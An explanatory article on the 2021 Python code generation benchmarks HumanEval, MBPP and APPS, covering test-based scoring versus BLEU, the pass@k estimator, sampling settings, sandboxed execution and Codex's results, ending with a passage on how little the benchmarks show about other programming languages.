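# HumanEval, MBPP and APPS: what the Python code generation tests of 2021 measured, and what they cannot say about other programming languages

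## What is a code generation benchmark, and why did three appear in 2021?

A code generation benchmark is a fixed set of programming problems with a rule for scoring the answers, which lets researchers compare different computer systems. The benchmarks HumanEval, MBPP and APPS all came out between May and August 2021. They measure how well language models, the kind of AI system behind today's chatbots, write Python programs.

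Code generation has an older name, program synthesis, which means producing a program that satisfies a given specification. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021), which introduced MBPP, dates the ambition to the 1940s and 50s. For most of the time since, the specification was either a logical formula or a few example inputs with their correct outputs, and the programs were in small special-purpose languages, such as one for rearranging text in spreadsheet cells. *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2021) criticizes both kinds of specification. A formula requires someone to express the goal in logic first, and examples seldom settle what the program should do, since "2 gives 4" fits both doubling and squaring. A description in ordinary English is easier to write, but until language models improved,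 few systems could turn one into a working program in a general-purpose language such as Python or C++.

### Language models and Python functions

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word, part of a word or a symbol) that could come next. To produce text, a program picks one token, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer text. Repeating this produces a paragraph, or a Python function if the text so far looks like the beginning of one. The model learns Python's grammar from the code in its training data, so nobody has to program it in.

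Sampling means picking the next token at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often sampling picks a token other than the most likely one. The sampler raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, they keep those probabilities at a temperature of 1, but change to about 0.94 and 0.06 at 0.5, and to about 0.67 and 0.33 at 2. At zero, the sampler always picks the most likely token.

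Because of sampling, the same request produces different programs on different attempts, some right and some wrong. The best temperature depends on how many attempts the model gets. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced both HumanEval and Codex, a language model that OpenAI had trained further on Python files from the code-hosting site GitHub. For a version of Codex with 679 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size), a temperature of 0.2 worked best with one attempt per problem and 0.8 with a hundred. More varied attempts help when there are a hundred, because only one has to be right. Austin and colleagues saw the same pattern in Google's models, where higher temperatures already did better with ten attempts.

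What these models had to write was mostly functions, the named, reusable pieces from which programmers build larger programs. Here is a short one, cut down from a HumanEval problem:

```python
def incr_list(l: list):
    """Return list with elements incremented by 1."""
    return [i + 1 for i in l]
```

The first line, the signature, gives the function's name and its single parameter, `l`, which should be a list. The text between triple quotes is the docstring, and the last line is the body, which computes the result. Calling `incr_list([1, 2, 3])` gives `[2, 3, 4]`.

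Python ignores a function's docstring when it computes the result, but programmers rely on it. Under the conventions in *PEP 257* (Goodger and van Rossum, 2001), a docstring should summarise what the function does and document its arguments, its return value and any restrictions on when to call it. A docstring that does this is a specification in plain English. Because it sits directly above the body, a model that continues text can take a signature and a docstring and write the code.

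### From resemblance to running the code

Researchers first scored generated code with methods borrowed from machine translation, where a system's output is usually compared with a human reference translation. According to *Leveraging Automated Unit Tests for Unsupervised Code Translation* (2021), early studies of translation between programming languages required either an exact match with the reference or a high BLEU score. BLEU, introduced in 2002, measures the share of short word sequences in a candidate text that also occur in the reference, and penalizes candidates that are too short. For code, it compares tokens instead of words. *CodeBLEU* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2020) described this kind of score as the most popular way to evaluate code synthesis.

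The trouble is that there are endlessly many ways to write the same program. This version of the function above behaves identically:

```python
def incr_list(l: list):
    result = []
    for number in l:
        result.append(number + 1)
    return result
```

The two bodies have very little text in common, so the second one gets a low resemblance score. Wrong code can just as easily get a high one. If the plus sign in the original is changed to a minus, nearly every token still matches, but the function gives wrong answers. Ren and colleagues give the example of a function meant to compute the mean of an array, which differs from the reference only in returning the wrong variable and scores 95.47 out of 100.

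The alternative is to run the code. A unit test is a small program that calls a function on a fixed input and checks the output. In Python it can be one line:

```python
assert incr_list([1, 2, 3]) == [2, 3, 4]
```

If the two sides differ, Python stops with an error. Judging a program by functional correctness means checking whether it passes its tests, whatever its code looks like. Both versions of `incr_list` pass this test, but the version with the minus sign fails.

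Chen and colleagues credit two earlier projects with the move to this standard. In *SPoC*, Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019) at Stanford turned pseudocode, a line-by-line description of a program in English, into C++. They collected 18,356 programs written for 677 competition problems, with test cases for each, and accepted an answer only if it compiled and passed. They pointed out that an exact-match rule would reject some correct programs, since `if (b)` and `if (b == true)` mean the same thing when `b` is a true-or-false value. In *Unsupervised Translation of Programming Languages*, Lachaux, Roziere and colleagues (2020) introduced TransCoder, a Facebook model that translates functions between C++, Java and Python. They checked whether each translation returned the same outputs as the reference on the same inputs. Of the translations from C++ to Java, 60.9% passed the tests but only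 3.1% matched the reference exactly, so an exact-match rule would have rejected about nineteen in every twenty correct translations.

Lachaux and colleagues also concluded that BLEU tracks correctness poorly, though their own results show closer agreement than that suggests. They report six directions of translation, and ranking them by BLEU gives the same order as ranking them by test results. But BLEU doesn't reflect the size of the differences. Translation from Python had a BLEU score of 65.4 into C++ and 64.6 into Java, while the share of correct translations was 32.2% for C++ and only 24.7% for Java.

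In the Codex paper, Chen and colleagues sampled answers to the HumanEval problems from the 12-billion-parameter Codex, computed each answer's BLEU score against the reference solution, and plotted the scores of right and wrong answers separately. The scores overlapped heavily, and in the four randomly chosen problems they show, no cut-off would cleanly separate working programs from broken ones.

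That alone does not rule out BLEU for comparing models, since a measure can be noisy on single answers but accurate on average. The APPS results help show whether this is true of BLEU. Hendrycks and colleagues tested several models, including a small version of OpenAI's GPT-2 (0.1 billion parameters) and the openly available GPT-Neo (2.7 billion), on problems at three levels of difficulty. They compared each generated program with every human solution to its problem and kept the highest BLEU score.

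| Model and measure | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 0.1B, BLEU | 26.8 | 29.7 | 30.2 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B, BLEU | 27.1 | 29.1 | 29.3 |
| GPT-2 0.1B, average share of tests passed | 5.64% | 6.93% | 4.37% |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B, average share of tests passed | 14.68% | 9.85% | 6.54% |

On the competition problems, the smaller model has the higher BLEU score, 30.2 to 29.3, although GPT-Neo passed about 50% more tests. BLEU also rises with difficulty for both models, while GPT-Neo's share of tests passed falls by more than half. The 0.9-point BLEU gap on competition problems is small, and neither model fully solved any of them, so this is weak evidence that BLEU generally favours worse models. The introductory problems are stronger evidence against BLEU, because GPT-Neo passed more than two and a half times as many tests there, yet the two models' BLEU scores differed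 by only 0.3.

Austin and colleagues added a third finding of the same kind with their largest model, which had 137 billion parameters. They found little relation between the average BLEU score of the model's answers to a problem and the share of those answers that worked. They point out that renaming a program's variables can reduce its overlap with the reference without changing what the program does.

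Ren and colleagues objected that the TransCoder measure, which runs the code, was impractical because researchers would have to set it up separately for each programming language, with the right compilers and enough computing power. They proposed a better resemblance score, CodeBLEU, which gives extra weight to a language's keywords and also compares the two programs' grammatical structure and the way values pass between variables. It agreed with programmers' ratings more closely than plain BLEU did, but it still rewards likeness to a reference, and the 2021 benchmarks used tests instead. The practical objection was fair, though, because a unit test needs a working installation of the language and somebody to write the test in it, whereas plain BLEU needs only a reference solution.

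### Three tests in four months

By early 2021 researchers had the scoring method but no good set of problems to use it on. Kulal and colleagues had tests, but their pseudocode spelled out the program line by line, so the model did not have to work out the solution itself. TransCoder's input was a finished program in another language. CONCODE, a large collection of Java functions with English descriptions, had no tests, and its descriptions, such as "Convert mixed case to underscores", averaged under fifteen words. Meanwhile the models were getting better. Chen and colleagues recall that GPT-3, OpenAI's general language model of 2020, could write simple programs from Python docstrings although OpenAI had not trained it specifically to write code. Nobody could properly measure how far that ability went.

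APPS, the Automated Programming Progress Standard, came first, in May 2021. Hendrycks and colleagues, most of them at the University of California, Berkeley, gathered 10,000 problems from coding-challenge websites, each with a full description in English and test cases. They wanted to test models the way companies test job applicants, by giving them a problem description and running the code they write.

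HumanEval followed on July 7, when Chen and colleagues at OpenAI published it alongside Codex. (OpenAI reused the name Codex in May 2025 for a different system, a software engineering agent.) They wrote its 164 problems by hand because Codex had been trained on a large part of GitHub and might have already seen the answers to problems taken from the web. More than ten public GitHub repositories held solutions to problems from Codeforces, a competition site that had supplied part of APPS. Each HumanEval problem asks for a single function, given its signature and docstring.

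Google Research released MBPP, short for Mostly Basic Programming Problems, in August. Austin and colleagues had noticed that models did badly on competition problems, and they suspected that the wording was a cause. Competition problems often hide the algorithm in a story, so a low score may reflect trouble understanding the story as much as trouble writing code. MBPP instead has 974 short tasks meant for an entry-level programmer to solve. Paid contributors with a basic knowledge of Python described the tasks in plain terms, usually in one sentence.

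In earlier work on functional correctness, Kulal and colleagues ran their tests in C++, and Lachaux and colleagues ran theirs in C++, Java and Python. APPS, HumanEval and MBPP run every answer as Python, so a correct solution in Java or C++ scores zero.

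## What does a HumanEval problem ask, and how is an answer scored?

The `incr_list` function from the previous section is problem 42 in the dataset that OpenAI publishes, where it has a longer docstring. The prompt, meaning the text that the model receives, consists of the signature and docstring shown there, with two example calls added before the closing quotes. The first is:

```python
    >>> incr_list([1, 2, 3])
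    [2, 3, 4]
```

The second does the same with a list of nine numbers. Examples in this form are called doctests. They look the way a programmer would type them into an interactive Python session, with the result underneath. The model has to carry on from the closing quotes and write the body. It doesn't see the three tests that will judge its answer. The first two are:

```python
def check(candidate):
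    assert candidate([]) == []
    assert candidate([3, 2, 1]) == [4, 3, 2]
```

Here `candidate` is the function the model wrote. The first test uses an empty list, which the docstring doesn't mention but any sensible solution handles. The third test is the docstring's second example with one number changed.

Each problem also comes with a reference solution, here `return [(e + 1) for e in l]`, which the scoring never uses. The Codex answer that Chen and colleagues print, the one-line body shown in the previous section, passes.

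Many prompts open with an import line such as `from typing import List`, so that the signature can specify a list of whole numbers or strings. A few include a complete helper function for the answer to call. Most give examples, though not always as doctests, and some give none. In one prompt without examples, n cars drive along an endless road towards n others, and the function must return the number of collisions if every car carries on undamaged. The correct function body is `return n**2`. Prompts range from 115 to about 1,360 characters, and *Self-Explained Keywords Empower Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2024) puts the average length at 68 words.

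### Easy problems and hard ones

Chen and colleagues show the range of difficulty with three problems, and for each they give the probability that a single answer from the 12-billion-parameter Codex passes.

| Function | Task | Chance that one answer passes |
|---|---|---|
| `incr_list` | Add 1 to every number in a list | 0.9 |
| `solution` | Add up the odd numbers that are in even positions of a list | 0.17 |
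| `decode_cyclic` | Undo a simple scrambling of a string | 0.005 |

The second problem takes one line of Python, but its two conditions, one on the number and one on its position, are easy to mix up. Python also counts positions from zero. This isn't stated in the docstring, but one of its examples makes it clear, because the result for `[5, 8, 7, 1]` is 12, the sum of 5 and 7.

For `decode_cyclic`, the prompt contains a finished function, `encode_cyclic`, which splits a string into groups of three characters and moves the first character of each group to the end, so that `abc` becomes `bca`. The answer has to reverse this, and the prompt gives no example. The reference solution calls `encode_cyclic` twice on the encoded string, because three moves return each group to its original order. A 0.005 chance of solving the problem means one success in 200 attempts on average.

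Codex's mistakes often come from a small extra rule in the problem. One problem asks for the number of vowels in a word, where "y" counts only if it is the last letter. Chen and colleagues print eight randomly chosen Codex answers to it, and all eight are wrong. Four count every "y", three never count it, and one always returns zero.

Chen and colleagues count an average of 7.7 tests per problem, while *Self-Explained Keywords Empower Large Language Models for Code Generation* gives 9.6 for the same set. The counts may differ because the files don't make clear what counts as one test. The tests for `decode_cyclic` consist of one assertion that a loop runs on 100 random strings. The vowel problem includes the line `assert True`, which can't fail. In `sort_third`, three of the seven assertions compare the answer's output with itself. The number of assertions also varies a lot between problems.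 One about matching brackets has twelve, while one about removing duplicates from a list has only one, which is identical to the example in its docstring.

Writing the problems by hand kept out copied text, but Chen and colleagues don't guarantee that the problems are new. Some are standard textbook exercises, such as finding the greatest common divisor of two integers or computing the nth Fibonacci number.

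### From prompt to verdict

The model starts with the prompt and adds one token at a time, as the previous section described, but nucleus sampling limits each choice to the most likely tokens. It keeps as many as it takes for their probabilities to add up to a threshold called top-p, which Chen and colleagues set to 0.95. If five tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3, 0.07, 0.02 and 0.01, the first two add up to only 0.9 and the first three to 0.97, so the sampler keeps three and rescales their probabilities to about 0.62, 0.31 and 0.07. Dropping the unlikely tokens helps with code because a single absurd token can break a program. If every token had a 1% chance of being absurd, about 40% of 50-token answers would contain at least one.

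The model keeps writing after the function is complete, often starting another one, because it was trained on whole files, where another function usually comes next. Chen and colleagues therefore cut the text at the first new line with `def`, `class`, `if`, `print` or the comment sign `#` at the left margin. The body of a Python function is indented, so a line at the margin is outside the function.

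This rule can make a correct answer fail. If the model puts a helper function below the main one, the cut removes the helper, and the main function crashes when it tries to call it. A helper nested inside the main function is kept, and several of the reference solutions are written that way. The list of stop strings varies between setups. Northeastern University's *Programming Capabilities*, an exercise in which students build the procedure, leaves out the comment sign. That should make little difference, since Python ignores comments.

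The evaluation program then joins the prompt, the answer, the tests, and a last line into one Python program. The last line calls the tests on the finished function, in our example `check(incr_list)`. Python stops at the first assertion that fails. The answer passes only if the program runs to the end within a time limit, so there is no partial credit.

How strict this is can be seen in a problem that asks whether a number is prime. Its tests contain thirteen assertions. Three of the eight Codex answers that Chen and colleagues print for it are the same program:

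```python
    for i in range(2, n):
        if n % i == 0:
            return False
    return True
```

This code looks for a divisor between 2 and n − 1 and gives the right answer for every whole number from 2 upwards. But it returns `True` for 1, which is not prime, so it fails the seventh assertion and scores nothing, although it would pass the other twelve. The failure is fair because the docstring includes `is_prime(1)` as an example, with the result `False`.

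Running thousands of programs that nobody has read is risky. GitHub contains some malicious code, which a model trained on it could reproduce, and even an accidental bug can delete files. Chen and colleagues therefore ran the answers inside gVisor, a sandbox that gives a program an imitation of the computer's resources instead of the real ones. They chose it over an ordinary container, such as a Docker container, because containers can share resources with the host machine, which a malicious program might use to get out. Firewall rules blocked all network connections except those needed to control the experiment.

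People outside OpenAI have to arrange their own protection when they run generated code. In *human eval*, OpenAI's public version of the evaluation program, the line that runs the code is switched off, with a warning beside it, and users have to enable it themselves. The program marks each answer as "passed", "timed out" or "failed". Testing the suggested 200 answers per problem means running 32,800 programs, which takes about 16 minutes in OpenAI's example. OpenAI also warns that correct programs can fail if the machine runs short of memory.

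Most models are now chat models, built to answer requests rather than continue a text. EvalScope, an evaluation toolkit, therefore puts an instruction before the prompt that tells the model to implement the function and reply with only the code. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) instead has the models reason step by step before they answer. The problems and tests are the same, but the scores also depend on how well the model follows instructions, so they aren't strictly comparable with those from 2021.

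### Estimating pass@k

The usual score is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers to a problem passes, averaged over the problems. The simplest way to measure it is to generate k answers per problem and take the fraction of problems where at least one passes. Kulal and colleagues did this in their work on pseudocode. This estimate is right on average but noisy, because each problem contributes only a yes or a no.

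Chen and colleagues instead generated a larger number of answers, n, for each problem and counted the correct ones, c. They used n = 200 and values of k up to 100. The question is then what would have happened with only k answers. Imagine drawing k of the n answers at random. There are C(n, k) ways to do that, where C(n, k) is the number of different groups of k that n items can form. Of those groups, C(n − c, k) contain only wrong answers. The share of groups with at least one correct answer is therefore

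```text
pass@k for one problem = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
```

and the benchmark score is the average of this over all 164 problems. If there are fewer than k wrong answers, every group contains a correct one and the formula gives 1.

Suppose a model writes ten answers to a problem, two of them are correct, and we want pass@5. There are C(10, 5) = 252 groups of five, and C(8, 5) = 56 of them contain only wrong answers. The estimate is 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78.

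Chen and colleagues warn against a more obvious method because its results are too low on average. If two of ten answers are correct, this method estimates a 0.2 chance of success per attempt. The chance that all five attempts fail is then 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 0.33, which leaves a 0.67 chance that at least one succeeds.

The example on its own doesn't show that. If the true chance per attempt really is 0.2, the true pass@5 is 0.67, and the obvious formula has hit it exactly. But nobody knows the true chance, and ten answers to a problem like this contain exactly two correct ones only about 30% of the time. So what matters is how the formulas do over all the possible outcomes:

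| Correct answers out of 10 | How often this happens | Estimate from groups | Obvious formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 27% | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 30% | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 20% | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 9% | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| 5 or more | 3% | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Average | | 0.67 | 0.59 |

On average, the estimate from groups equals the true value, while the obvious formula falls short by about 0.08. This happens because pass@5 rises steeply when the chance of a correct answer per attempt is small and then flattens out. A run with one fewer correct answer than expected lowers the obvious formula's result from 0.67 to 0.41, but a run with one more raises it only to 0.83. Chen and colleagues also explain the shortfall by noting that the obvious formula amounts to drawing five answers from the ten and putting each one back before the next draw. It can therefore draw the same wrong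 answer twice, which makes five draws worth fewer than five real attempts.

The estimate from groups is unbiased. If each attempt has a true chance p of being correct, a group of k independent attempts has a chance (1 − p)^k of being entirely wrong. The estimator takes the share of all possible groups of k answers that are entirely wrong. Every group has that same chance, so the expected share is also (1 − p)^k, whatever n is. Chen and colleagues reach the same result by summing over every possible value of c.

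With the obvious formula, a lab could raise its pass@100 by generating more answers, without changing the model. Chen and colleagues found that some shortfall remains even when n is more than five times k. With the unbiased estimator, a small n makes a score noisier but not lower on average. This is useful because n varies in practice. *PythonSaga* (2024) points out that StarCoder's developers used 200 answers per problem for open code models but 20 for models they had to reach through a company's paid interface. With fewer than k answers, there is no unbiased estimate, and OpenAI's program doesn't report pass@k.

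Computing the formula takes some care because C(200, 100) has 59 digits. Chen and colleagues supply code that avoids such large numbers by multiplying small fractions, one for each correct answer. In the example above, 56/252 equals (1 − 5/9) × (1 − 5/10), or 2/9.

For k = 1 both formulas reduce to c/n, the share of answers that pass, so neither is biased. According to *PythonSaga*, most developers of code models report only this value. Some generate just one answer without randomness, always taking the most likely token, as *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) does with an extended version of HumanEval.

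Pass@k has to be calculated for each problem before averaging over problems. Codex's pass@1 was 28.8%. If every problem had exactly that chance per attempt, pass@10 would be about 97%, but Chen and colleagues measured 46.8%. Extra attempts help little on a hard problem like `decode_cyclic` or an easy one like `incr_list`, so a model's average pass@1 is not enough to calculate its pass@10.

### How precise is a score from 164 problems?

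One problem is worth 0.6 percentage points, and luck enters a score in two ways.

The first source of noise is which answers the model happens to produce. Sampling more answers per problem reduces it. With 200 answers per problem, the 95% margin of error from this source is at most about half a point for pass@1, and it is larger for higher k. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) puts the worst case for HumanEval at 3.4 points either way for pass@32 with 128 answers per problem, and 5.0 points for pass@16 with 32. The real noise is smaller, because the worst case assumes that every problem has the difficulty that produces the most noise.

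The second source of uncertainty is the choice of problems, which generating more answers doesn't reduce. If we treat the 164 problems as a random sample from a large pool of similar ones, and count each as either solved or not, the standard error of a score p is the square root of p(1 − p)/164. For a score near 29%, this is about 3.5 points. A 95% interval extends about twice that on each side, from roughly 22% to 36%.

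Seven points is slightly too wide a margin for a pass@1 that averages many answers per problem, because each problem then contributes a fraction instead of a yes or a no, and fractions vary less. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* gives an example. Its margins appear to be single standard errors, which have to be doubled for a 95% interval. One model's pass@8 of 56.7% has a margin of 3.9 points, which matches the formula. For another model's pass@1 of 45.2%, the formula would also give 3.9, but the published margin is only 2.0.

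Strong models on that list score too close together to rank with confidence. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b has a pass@1 of 94.7% and Qwen3-4B has 93.3%, a gap of about two problems, with margins of 1.0 and 1.3 points. Comparing results problem by problem can be more precise than comparing overall percentages, because both models are tested on the same 164 problems and a problem that is hard for one is often hard for the other.

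The problems are also not a true random sample, because people at OpenAI wrote them rather than drawing them from a pool. The interval only describes how far a score might move if the same people wrote another 164 problems in the same style. It doesn't show how well a model would do at other kinds of programming.

### The best of a hundred

A high pass@100 means that at least one of a hundred attempts probably works, but someone still has to find it. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the score of the best of k answers, picked by an oracle that already knows the unit tests.

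Programmers who practise test-driven development are nearly in that position, because they write the tests before the code. They could have a model produce a hundred candidates, run them all and keep one that passes. A person using autocomplete in an editor usually has no tests for a function they haven't written yet, and won't read a hundred versions of it. For this case Chen and colleagues tried choosing the answer whose tokens had the highest average log-probability, which is roughly the answer the model was most likely to write, adjusted for length. This worked better than picking at random but fell well short of the oracle.

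Pass@100 also gives a lot of credit for rare successes. A problem that the model solves once in 200 attempts adds 0.005 to the pass@1 total before averaging, but 0.5 to the pass@100 total, because half of all possible groups of 100 attempts contain the one correct answer. Weak tests are also more likely to accept at least one wrong program in 100 attempts than in a single attempt.

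## What did HumanEval show about Codex?

Chen and colleagues made Codex by fine-tuning GPT models, OpenAI's general-purpose language models. These models had up to 12 billion parameters and had already learned from ordinary text, and fine-tuning continued their training on code. In May 2020, OpenAI collected 179 GB of distinct Python files from 54 million public GitHub repositories. The team removed files that a program had probably generated, files with very long lines, and files with few letters or digits. This left 159 GB, or hundreds of millions of lines of Python, and the training ran for 100 billion tokens.

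OpenAI started from GPT because HumanEval's prompts are partly in English, and it expected a model that already knew English to do better. To its surprise, the resulting model learned faster but ended up no better than one trained only on code, possibly because there was so much code to train on. OpenAI also changed how the models split text into tokens. GPT-3's tokens suit English prose and are least efficient for the spaces that indent code, so OpenAI added single tokens for runs of spaces of different lengths. This cut the number of tokens needed to represent code by about 30%.

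### The scores

Chen and colleagues tested Codex at eight sizes, and the table below shows five of them. For comparison, they also tested two openly available models, GPT-Neo and GPT-J, and the largest free model from Tabnine, a company that sells code autocompletion.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, 12 million parameters | 2.0% | 3.6% | 8.6% |
| Codex, 85 million | 8.2% | 12.8% | 22.4% |
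| Codex, 300 million | 13.2% | 20.4% | 36.3% |
| Codex, 2.5 billion | 21.4% | 35.4% | 59.5% |
| Codex, 12 billion | 28.8% | 46.8% | 72.3% |
| GPT-Neo, 2.7 billion | 6.4% | 11.3% | 21.4% |
| GPT-J, 6 billion | 11.6% | 15.7% | 27.7% |
| Tabnine | 2.6% | 4.4% | 7.6% |

All these scores are history. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b now passes on 94.7% of single attempts.

Codex's score with 100 answers per problem is 70.2% in the Codex paper's abstract but 72.3% in its results table, a difference of three or four problems. GPT-J's pass@1 also differs, at 11.4% in the abstract and 11.6% in the table. Neither difference affects any comparison between the models.

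The 12-billion-parameter GPT model without the extra training on code solved none of the problems with one attempt at each, so nearly all of Codex's ability on this test came from the Python files. GPT-Neo and GPT-J scored between GPT and Codex because 8% of their training data came from GitHub. GPT-J scored a little lower than the 300-million-parameter Codex, despite having twenty times as many parameters.

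Larger Codex models did better at every step up in size. Chen and colleagues also measured how well each model predicted the next token in Python files kept out of training. The prediction error, called the loss, was proportional to the number of parameters raised to the power −0.13, so a model ten times as large had a loss about 26% lower. HumanEval scores rose just as smoothly with size. The 12-billion-parameter model, forty times the size of the 300-million one, scored roughly twice as high at each k.

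The best sampling temperature rises with the number of attempts, k, so the scores at different k don't all come from the same settings.

When no tests are available for choosing among Codex's answers, picking the one with the highest average log-probability per token beats a random pick, but picking by total log-probability can do slightly worse than random. The total favours short answers because each extra token lowers it. For example, if every token has a probability of 0.8 in a ten-token answer and 0.9 in a forty-token answer, the totals are −2.2 and −4.2, so the short answer is chosen even though its tokens are less probable. The averages are −0.22 and −0.11, which favour the long answer.

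### Codex-S, a version trained for this kind of problem

Most Python files on GitHub don't resemble a HumanEval problem. They contain classes, scripts, configuration settings and stored data. Chen and colleagues suspected that this mismatch was lowering the score, so they trained Codex further on standalone functions known to be correct and called the result Codex-S.

About 10,000 of the training problems came from programming contest and interview preparation websites. Each problem's description became its docstring. The websites often hide their full tests, so the team built tests from the examples in the descriptions, or submitted wrong solutions to find out what the hidden tests contained.

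Another 40,000 or so came from open source projects with automated tests. The team ran each project's tests, recorded every function's inputs and outputs, and turned these records into unit tests. Many of the functions were building blocks of command-line tools, which require little algorithmic thinking but need the programmer to follow instructions.

Some of these problems were bound to have docstrings too vague to settle what the function should do. To filter them out, the team had the 12-billion-parameter Codex write 100 answers to each problem and dropped the problem if none passed. This also removed clear problems that were too hard for the model. The largest Codex-S therefore trained only on problems that the plain Codex of the same size could already solve at least occasionally.

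The 12-billion-parameter Codex-S solved 37.7% of problems with a single attempt, up from 28.8% before the extra training. With 100 attempts per problem, picking the one with the highest average log-probability solved 44.5% of problems, and using the tests to pick solved 77.5%. Averaged over all model sizes, the extra training raised pass@1 by 6.5 percentage points and pass@100 by 15.1.

The same model scored 37.7% at a temperature of zero and 32.2% at 0.8. (The caption of the paper's opening chart gives 0.8 for every score in it, including the 37.7%, which conflicts with these results.) Choosing by log-probability from a hundred answers written at 0.8 scored 44.5%, about 12 points more than a random pick from those answers and about 7 more than a single answer at temperature zero. The 7-point gain requires generating a hundred answers instead of one.

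Chen and colleagues also tried choosing answers with Codex-D, a model they had trained to write docstrings from code. They kept the candidate answer for which Codex-D was most likely to write the original docstring. This worked better than picking at random but worse than choosing by average log-probability. People graded 1,640 of Codex-D's docstrings by hand and accepted only 20.3%.

Codex-S wrote correct code for more HumanEval problems than Codex did. But its training problems had the same format as HumanEval, so part of the gain may come from familiarity with the format, and the paper has no test that separates this from better programming.

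### Long instructions, mixed-up variables and buggy examples

HumanEval's problems differ from one another in many ways at once, which makes it difficult to see why Codex fails on a particular one. Chen and colleagues therefore made extra problems in which they could vary the number of instructions. They wrote 13 building blocks, each consisting of one line of English and one line of Python that changes a piece of text. A problem chains several blocks together. For example, the docstring might ask for the text in lowercase, without the letter "e", and with exclamation marks in place of spaces. The solution is:

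```python
s = s.lower()
s = s.replace("e", "")
s = s.replace(" ", "!")
```

This turns "Red Tea" into "rd!ta". Each step is trivial, and a human programmer who can chain two such steps can chain ten, but every added instruction cut the 12-billion-parameter model's pass rate by a factor of about two to three. At that rate, five more instructions would cut it by a factor of 32 to 243. A simple explanation is that the model got each added instruction right only a third to half of the time, and one mistake makes the whole answer wrong.

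Codex also attached operations to the wrong variables, especially when a docstring mentioned many of each. In one example, the function `do_work` receives the numbers x, y, z and w. The docstring asks it to add 3 to y, subtract 4 from x and from w, and multiply all four numbers together. Codex wrote this body (the comments are new):

```python
    t = y + 3    # correct
    u = x - 4    # correct
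    v = z * w    # w should be 4 smaller
    return v     # t and u are missing from the product
```

With x = 5, y = 1, z = 2 and w = 6, the right result is 1 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 16, but the function returns 12. The code runs without an error, so only a test of the output would catch the mistake.

A third experiment tested how the code placed before a HumanEval problem affected Codex's answer. Chen and colleagues wrote a subtly buggy solution to each of 30 problems. They then put three solved examples before every problem, with either correct or buggy solutions, and compared the results with those for the plain prompt. Codex did worst after the buggy examples and best after the correct ones, and the gap grew with model size. Telling it to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little.

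Codex imitates the style of its prompt, so a larger model is also better at imitating buggy code. The ordinary HumanEval score therefore underestimates how well the model could do with good examples in its prompt, and overestimates how well it would do in a file full of mistakes.

Chen and colleagues expected a strong student at the end of an introductory programming course to solve a larger share of the problems than the 12-billion-parameter Codex, even though the student would have seen far less code, but they did not test any students.

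### One language in the paper, a dozen in the product

The fine-tuning data and all the test problems were in Python. Chen and colleagues took this into account when they discussed jobs. They expected Codex to have more effect on work where Python is the main language, and added that future models might have different strengths. They also said that a "distinct production version" of Codex ran GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests lines and whole functions as a programmer types.

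GitHub (2021) had launched Copilot on June 29, eight days before the paper came out, and told users it worked especially well for Python, JavaScript, TypeScript, Ruby and Go. In a later version of the product page, *Your AI pair programmer*, GitHub added Java to the list and claimed that Copilot understood "dozens of languages".

The same page's section on how good Copilot is gives numbers only for Python. GitHub took Python functions with good tests from open source projects, deleted the bodies and had Copilot fill them in. Copilot got 43% right on the first try and 57% within ten tries. These aren't HumanEval problems, and Copilot's model had trained on public GitHub code, so it may have seen some of the functions before. GitHub's study of how often Copilot copies its training data was also limited to Python, covering 453,780 suggestions made to GitHub's own employees (GitHub, 2021).

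On August 10, OpenAI (2021) opened an improved Codex to outside developers. It described the model as "most capable in Python" but proficient in over a dozen languages, including JavaScript, Go, Perl, PHP, Ruby, Swift, TypeScript and Shell. The announcement gives no score for any of these languages. It shows that this was a different model from the one in the paper, since the training data included billions of lines of code instead of hundreds of millions. OpenAI also told users that the paper covered "earlier versions" of Codex.

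According to Visual Studio Magazine's *GitHub Copilot AI Improved, Offered as API* (2021), the newly released model solved 37% of benchmark problems, the earlier version behind Copilot solved 27%, and GPT-3 solved none. The article doesn't name the benchmark, but it was probably HumanEval, because the figures are close to the HumanEval scores of Codex-S, Codex and GPT. The 37% would then be a Python result too. On OpenAI's forum, a games programmer noticed that C++ wasn't on the list and asked how accurate the model was outside Python.

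For other languages, the public evidence was mostly demonstrations. In OpenAI's launch video, Codex built a small game in JavaScript from conversational English commands. TechTalks' *What to expect from OpenAI’s Codex API* (2021) points out that when the presenters asked for a condition for losing the game, Codex wrote code that reacted to the space bar, and they had to reword the request. Such a demonstration shows that the model can write JavaScript, but not how often the JavaScript works. TechTalks also noted that the video left out the trouble with multi-step tasks that the paper describes.

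Outside researchers began comparing Codex's performance in Python and Java in November 2021. *Automatic Program Repair with OpenAI's Codex* used *QuixBugs*, a set of 40 small buggy programs that exist in both languages, and found that Codex could fix up to 23 in Python and 14 in Java. This fits OpenAI's claim that Python was Codex's strongest language, though repairing a program is a different task from writing one.

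The next comparison had the opposite result. In *An Empirical Evaluation of GitHub Copilot's Code Suggestions*, Nguyen and Nadi (2022) gave Copilot 33 problems from LeetCode, a programming practice website, in four languages. They submitted its first suggestion each time and counted it as correct only if it passed all the site's tests.

| Language | Solved, out of 33 | Failed to compile or crashed | Listed by GitHub as a strong language |
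|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 19 (57%) | 1 | yes |
| Python | 14 (42%) | 5 | yes |
| C | 13 (39%) | 11 | no |
| JavaScript | 9 (27%) | 11 | yes |

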